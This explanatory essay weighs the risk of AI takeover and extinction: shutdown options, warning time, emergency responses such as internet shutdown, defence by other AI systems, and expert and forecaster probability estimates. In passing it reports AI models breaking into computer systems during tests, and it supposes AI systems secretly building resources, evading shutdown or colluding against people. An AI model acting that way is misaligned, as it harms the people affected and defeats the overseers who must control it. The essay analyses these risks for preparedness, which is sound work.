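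According to Reporter.gr, computer science professor Subbarao Kambhampati objects that extinction scenarios often treat people as bystanders waiting to lose control. He calls AI a "sociotechnical system", one that includes the people and institutions around the software. His objection is fair for any scenario in which nobody tries to shut the AI down, but people can still respond too late or to the wrong threat.

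### Who holds the switch?

People own the data centres, power stations and armies, and a government has already used its power to shut off AI models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Mythos later returned in a limited form with more safeguards.

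This shows that a government can withdraw a leading model that runs on a law-abiding company's computers, but not that anyone could switch off a system that had copied itself elsewhere. Such an order also couldn't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

People also have to be willing to use the off switch. Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would benefit if all companies slowed down, but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. Countries face the same dilemma. Switching a model off becomes more disruptive as more hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on it.

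The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that people can control AI systems if they make the effort. It blames the year's break-ins by AI models on staff who disabled safeguards or left systems running unattended. If so, better habits would prevent many incidents. But these staff worked at the companies that know the systems best, so it would be optimistic to expect others to be more careful.

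### How much warning would people get?

In a 2025 study of human extinction, RAND judged that the threats it examined would probably unfold slowly enough for people to respond. Making enough gas to overheat the planet, for instance, would take years. Even in a fast pandemic, some communities would have time to isolate themselves.

How much warning people get depends on how early they notice and how fast the danger grows. Suppose an AI system's secret build-up of machines becomes unstoppable at a certain size, and people discover it at 1% of that size. It then has to double log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 times before it is too late:

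- if it doubles every year: 6.6 years of warning
- if it doubles every month: 6.6 months of warning

Governments that needed a year to agree on a response would have plenty of time in the first case and none in the second.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that a slow attack doesn't help people who have already lost control. The warning therefore has to come before the takeover, which may be hard if the early steps look like ordinary business, such as winning contracts or taking over routine work in a ministry.

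*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Some governments have begun to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

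An attack that everyone notices can still be hard to interpret. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND crisis exercise about a cyberattack by an unknown party. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials. In the scenario, the attack hit vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. An AI system would therefore benefit from any delay in identifying it, even if it had done nothing to cause the confusion.

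Players in the exercise thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down the affected machines, and many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the time they learned the cause. This is good evidence that officials lacked a plan. It is not evidence that AI agents could spread worldwide, because the designers had written that into the story. The players also found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

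### Emergency measures

An AI system depends on data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes responses that target these. For accidents, such as AI agents that interact too fast for people to supervise, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Against a system that actively resists control, he recommends deliberate escalation:

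1. Authorities watch the system more closely and isolate the machines it uses.
2. They shut down networks and cut off its access to computing.
3. As a last resort, they shut down power and production, and accept terrible harm to people in order to prevent something worse.

The last step shows why having an off switch is less reassuring than it sounds. Hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries need electricity too.

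Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's extinction study, has also examined the most drastic options. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, compares three measures that the United States might in theory take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect:

| Measure | Main cost | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear explosions high above the ground, to damage electronics | Ruined power grids, and a risk that other countries would take it for a nuclear attack | Nobody knows how much equipment it would disable |
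| Shutting down the global internet | Severe disruption of finance, public safety and infrastructure | The internet has no single switch, and a shutdown would contain the AI system without removing it |
| AI tools that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power | The tools could cause harm or escape control themselves | They are still speculative |

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are the most likely of the three to work, but he doesn't expect any of them to be reliable. He concludes that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

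His pessimism applies to a very advanced system that has spread around the world, or soon will, and that can keep going without human maintainers, which no present system could do. He deliberately left out local, targeted measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when people know where the system is. The earlier people act, the more they can rely on such measures.

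### Would other AI systems protect people?

Many people hope that loyal AI systems would stop a disloyal one. If several companies and countries had systems of similar strength, a system that rebelled would face all the others. It would also have to steal or hide its computing power, while the defenders could use whole data centres openly. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions people would put on defensive AI to keep it under control.

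The argument depends on whether the systems would fail separately or together. Suppose there are ten equally powerful systems, and each has a 10% chance (an invented number) of turning against people. If their failures are independent:

- chance that at least one turns: 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%
- chance that six or more turn: about 0.015%, or 1 in 7,000

If ten AI systems each have a 10% chance of turning against people, and they fail independently, at least one will probably rebel, but the chance that rebels outnumber loyal systems is only about 1 in 7,000. If the systems are so alike that they always fail together, the chance that all ten rebel is 1 in 10.

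Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Rival companies train their models with similar methods on much of the same text. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which suggests that similar models can fail in similar ways. But the models weren't working together. Karnofsky worries that AI systems everywhere would side with one another against people, which would require them to share an aim as well as similar flaws.

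People can make joint failure less likely by using defenders that differ from the systems they guard against. A company could have another developer's model check its agents' work, or use a simple program that blocks any payment above a set amount. Narrow tools are also easier to trust, because a program that only scans for intruders has little power to misuse. But a tool that has to chase a clever opponent across many networks needs more freedom, and Vermeer doubts whether it could be both effective and fully under control.

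Even AI systems that stay under human control could fail to stop uncontrolled ones if attacking is easier than defending. *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) describes a scenario in which companies and governments keep control of their own AI systems but can't protect people from the war and pollution that uncontrolled ones cause.

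### Attack and defence in software

Software security offers the best data on how AI affects attackers and defenders. Both sides search programs for flaws that could let an intruder in, defenders to fix them and attackers to break in.

AI has greatly increased the number of security flaws that people find. More than 100,000 entered the public record between January and mid-November 2026 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The number that attackers exploit has grown much more slowly. The figures below come from the security firm VulnCheck, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) and *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and from Google, as reported in the same magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

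| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws disclosed per month (Google) | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,477 in July 2026 |
| Newly exploited flaws per month (VulnCheck) | about 74 in 2025 | about 82 in the first half of 2026 |
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.5 in 2025 | 18 in 2026, up to September |
| Median time from publication to first exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
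| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 29% in 2025 | 23% in the first half of 2026 |

VulnCheck and Google count exploited flaws differently. The number of exploited flaws rose by about 12% based on VulnCheck's figures and about 71% based on Google's, but the number of disclosed flaws rose faster than either. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher behind these figures, thinks the evidence so far suggests that the best AI models help defenders more than attackers.

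That may be true, but the 1.3% figure is weak evidence about attackers' own use of AI. Researchers reported all 1,061 flaws publicly. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI keeps quiet about it, and if someone later discovers the attack, the flaw probably won't be recorded as AI-found. A lower share of exploited flaws also doesn't help anyone if the total number exploited still rises.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Large companies are fixing far more flaws than before. Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449, up from 309 a year earlier, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Elsewhere it is harder to tell how much gets fixed. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Claude to search for flaws, produced more than 23,000 findings, but only 126 had led to published entries by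 July. The rest may include false alarms as well as flaws that still need fixing.

Publishing a fix can also alert attackers to the flaw. Google suspects that most of the growth in exploitation comes from attackers turning published flaws into working attacks faster, possibly by using AI to study the fixes. In one case, an AI system discovered a serious flaw in remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more followed within a week. An organisation that took a month to install the fix would have been exposed for most of that time.

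VulnCheck's figures stop at the end of June, so they leave out the autumn rise in attacks by people using AI agents, which the NCSC reported in November. In 2026, Google counted an average of 11 flaws a month that attackers exploited before a fix was available, but 22 in August. One high month could be a coincidence, and figures for the second half of the year will be better evidence.

### Do germs and robots work the same way?

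Defenders have some advantages in software that they would lack elsewhere. A company can examine its own code before anyone attacks it, and can send a finished fix to millions of computers within hours. A new vaccine, by contrast, needs months of testing and manufacturing, and someone has to give it to each person. If AI sped up the design of diseases and vaccines equally, the attacker could still gain, because designing a vaccine is only a small part of protecting people with it.

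Physical obstacles slow the attacker too. As Eric Xing argued, turning a biological design into a working organism is far harder than running a piece of code. Some defences also work against new diseases. A good mask or air filter stops airborne germs whatever their genes, so defenders don't have to guess which germ an attacker will choose. But masks and filters have to be installed, or at least stockpiled, before the outbreak starts.

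Defending against robots falls between defending against software attacks and biological ones. A manufacturer can fix a flaw in its drones' software remotely, but a city under attack by armed drones needs nets, guns or drones of its own, which factories have to build. People start with nearly all the factories and have an advantage as long as they keep control of them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that governments and companies delay or restrict wide access to AI abilities that favour attackers, while helping defenders use AI sooner. For example, a software company might get a few months to search its own products for flaws with a new model before anyone else could use it. The delay helps only if defenders use the time to install fixes, and it works poorly if a rival developer releases an equally capable open-weight model the next week.

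### Preparing to take a hit

Defences will sometimes fail, so many researchers also want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to keep working during a disaster and recover afterwards. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning or slowing the race to advanced AI.

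Resilience would also make emergency measures easier to use. A president who knows that hospitals have backup power and that shops can sell food without the internet is more likely to order a shutdown in time. Gruetzemacher adds that this could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less sure of succeeding. Deterrence would work only on a system that weighed its chances and had something to lose by failing, so one that expected people to delete it anyway might still try.

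He also thinks people can protect themselves from a superintelligence without outsmarting it, by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. If a power station has a shutdown lever that works only by hand, no software can stop an engineer from pulling it. Mathematical protections call for a little more caution, because Claude's attack on HAWK showed that experts can be wrong about which limits are real.

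Many of these preparations would be useful even if AI never attacked anyone. In Scientific American, Vermeer recommended reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases that could overheat the planet, and monitoring more closely for pandemics, all of which would lower the risk of extinction from any cause. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* argues that such defenses would also protect against human misuse of AI. Aligning a superintelligence with its owner's wishes would not stop an owner who wanted to conquer the world, but a society that could withstand an attack by a superintelligence would be safe whether the AI or its owner started it.

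Resilience can make extinction less likely by raising the chance that some people survive a catastrophe and rebuild. However, one contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct, which is a good reason not to let resilience replace prevention.

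Stores of food and medicine could carry people through a pandemic or a long blackout, because those end, but they would be of little use against an AI system that already ruled the world. The most useful preparations for that danger work before a takeover is complete, such as manual controls at power stations and a way for governments to talk to each other when the internet is down.

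## What odds do experts give, and what do the odds measure?

How much governments should spend on such preparations depends partly on how likely the disaster is. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade is one of many from prominent people in AI. They often call the figure p(doom), short for "probability of doom."

| Person | Estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
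| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | existential catastrophe |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | about 20% | "doom", not defined |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% | "doom", not defined |

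Axios collected most of these figures in September 2026. The wording of Amodei's estimate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and LeCun's number comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Amodei and Hinton give similar odds, but for different outcomes. A war that killed a billion people would fit Amodei's description but not Hinton's.

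Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The differing reports of Yampolskiy's estimate support this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives it as 99%, *The AI Risk Spectrum* as 99.9% and Axios as 99.99%. Although these figures sound similar, they put humanity's chance of escaping at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

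### Surveys of AI researchers

In a survey, at least, many people answer identically worded questions. AI Impacts ran the largest survey in autumn 2023, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each researcher saw only one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answers to all three.

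| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median in the third row, for extinction or disempowerment through losing control of AI, is twice the median for those outcomes from AI advances of any kind. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause those outcomes and can't be more likely than all of them together. Perhaps the third row's median is higher because the wording brings a particular story to mind.

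All three versions also combine extinction and subjugation, which need separate estimates. A researcher who saw a 10% chance of AI killing everyone and one who saw a 10% chance of it ruling eight billion living people could give the same answer. This is easy to miss. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for instance, cites the 14.4% as a risk of extinction.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but leaves room for bias. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, perhaps because the arguments are persuasive, or because worried people spend more time on them. An extreme case of self-selection comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey used a modified version of the first question, and the mean answer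 before the event began was 50.5%.

### Forecasters in 2022 and 2026

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, aimed to improve forecasts by having participants argue with one another. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons or other risks. The rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events over the next year or two. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

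They also defined their terms. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for the period up to 2100, from all causes:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
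| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialists | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe suggests that specialists thought about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, against about 11% for superforecasters. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, but the groups seem to have disagreed about both how often catastrophes happen and how hard it is to kill the last survivors. They disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%.

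The institute now questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public several times a year. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of people within five years, if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid case it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

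| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers show how the odds change with capability. If progress is rapid, the forecasters' estimates of the risk are five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. The forecasters explained that faster progress also leaves society less time to adapt, so more capable AI doesn't account for the whole increase.

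The question leaves out takeovers that kill few people. It includes disasters that kill 10% of people, which at today's population would mean about 830 million deaths and some 7.5 billion survivors. The panel gave much higher odds to smaller disasters. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, so the superforecasters' low odds of extinction don't come from a belief that AI is harmless.

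### Carlsmith's six premises

A single probability doesn't show the reasoning behind it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. An existential catastrophe here means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand what power over people would allow them to do, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

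In 2023 the company Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the same premises. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise | Mainly about | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | capability | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | human choices | 80% | 90% |
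| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | motive | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | motive and capability | 65% | 25% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | capability | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | values | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

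Premises 1 and 5 are the ones mainly about capability, although premise 5 also depends on how well people defend themselves. Changing only those two gives:

- premise 1 certain: 7.9%
- premise 5 certain: 12.8%
- both certain: 19.8%
- premise 5 at the superforecasters' 5%, premise 1 unchanged: 0.6%

The result therefore ranges from 0.6% to 19.8%, a factor of about 30, even with Carlsmith's beliefs about AI's motives unchanged. Most of that range comes from premise 5, that AI could defeat a world that had already suffered $1 trillion of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. This is much less settled than premise 1, which AI's recent progress in hacking and mathematics has already made much easier to believe. Making premise 1 certain would raise the total by only about half.

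Motive matters just as much in this calculation. Carlsmith put premise 3 at 40%, the same as premise 5, so making premise 3 certain would also give 12.8%. If both capability premises were certain and the other four kept his values, the total would still be below 20%.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the figures. Using low or high values for each premise, the total could range from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but his note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had changed his mind about capability. His premises also leave out people using AI to seize power or cause extinction, so the total doesn't cover all the danger from AI.

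Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also make the total too low. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% on any premise can't get more than 53% from six of them (0.9^6). The superforecasters' figures multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% when they estimated the whole chain directly. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and still got about 5%, although he admitted he was used to his earlier numbers by then.

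### Why months of discussion changed so little

Tournament participants argued for four months but did little to change one another's minds. One participant later said there had been "barely any arguing" in their group and that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the case for AI risk. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

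The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, on which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates remained far apart, so lack of effort can't explain the gap. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

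Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90%, and the worried group put it at 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people in every field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

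The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people miserable in that time, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing and which outcomes count.

The groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Yet the researchers expected the answer to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups' forecasts by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted demonstrations, while the worried group cared more about progress in alignment, so the same evidence often persuaded only one group.

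Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

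The forecasts that can be checked so far don't show whether superforecasters or specialists are right about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, while specialists had given 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

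The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI may matter less than it seems. In Carlsmith's chain, speed mainly affects premise 1, which they already put at 80%, so raising it to 100% would multiply their total by only 1.25. Their low odds come mostly from the 25% and 5% they gave to large-scale damage and disempowerment, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is weak evidence about either.

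### Do base rates help?

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. Superhuman AI has no close precedent, so the answer depends on what one compares it to. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried several comparisons:

- **New species.** When humans arrived on new continents, many large animals died out, as many as 67% in the worst case. Averaging this with milder examples gives about 7%.
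- **Known threats to humanity.** The chance that asteroids, exploding stars or biological weapons will kill everyone averages about 0.005%.
- **Frightening inventions.** None has caused extinction so far, which leaves a chance of roughly 0.6% to 6% for the next one.

The range for inventions comes from a standard rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* inventions without a human extinction, one common version of the rule puts the chance that the next one causes extinction at 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). Someone who counts seven truly threatening inventions gets 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 6%, while someone who counts 80 gets 0.5 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends on which inventions the forecaster chooses to count. The absence of past extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be alive to make the estimate if one had happened.

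Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range for the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control was 5% to 60%. These ranges are too wide to settle the argument between the worried group, who compared AI to intelligent species that displaced others, and the sceptics, who thought of a world that usually changes slowly. But base rates give little support to near-certainty of extinction or to dismissing the danger as pure fantasy, and they suggest that AI is likelier to gain a large share of control than to kill everyone.

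### Reading capability from a low number

AI can't cause a disaster without the power to do it, so anyone who gives a 20% chance of disaster must think there is at least a 20% chance that the power will exist. But a low estimate of disaster doesn't imply a low chance that the power will exist. The sceptics' 0.12% could come from doubts about AI's power, or from doubts that anyone or anything would use it to destroy humanity.

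The definition of catastrophe can leave out even more. The 2023 study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a million-year collapse in which either fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was smaller than $1 trillion a year. Someone who was certain that AI would permanently rule eight billion people in a rich world could therefore have put the odds of existential catastrophe at 0%.

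None of these surveys measured what forecasters think about capability, which would require asking them whether AI with specified skills and machinery would succeed if it tried to kill or rule everyone. Carlsmith's fifth premise comes closest to that question, because it assumes that AI systems are already seeking power and doing enormous damage. Carlsmith gave it a 40% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 5%.
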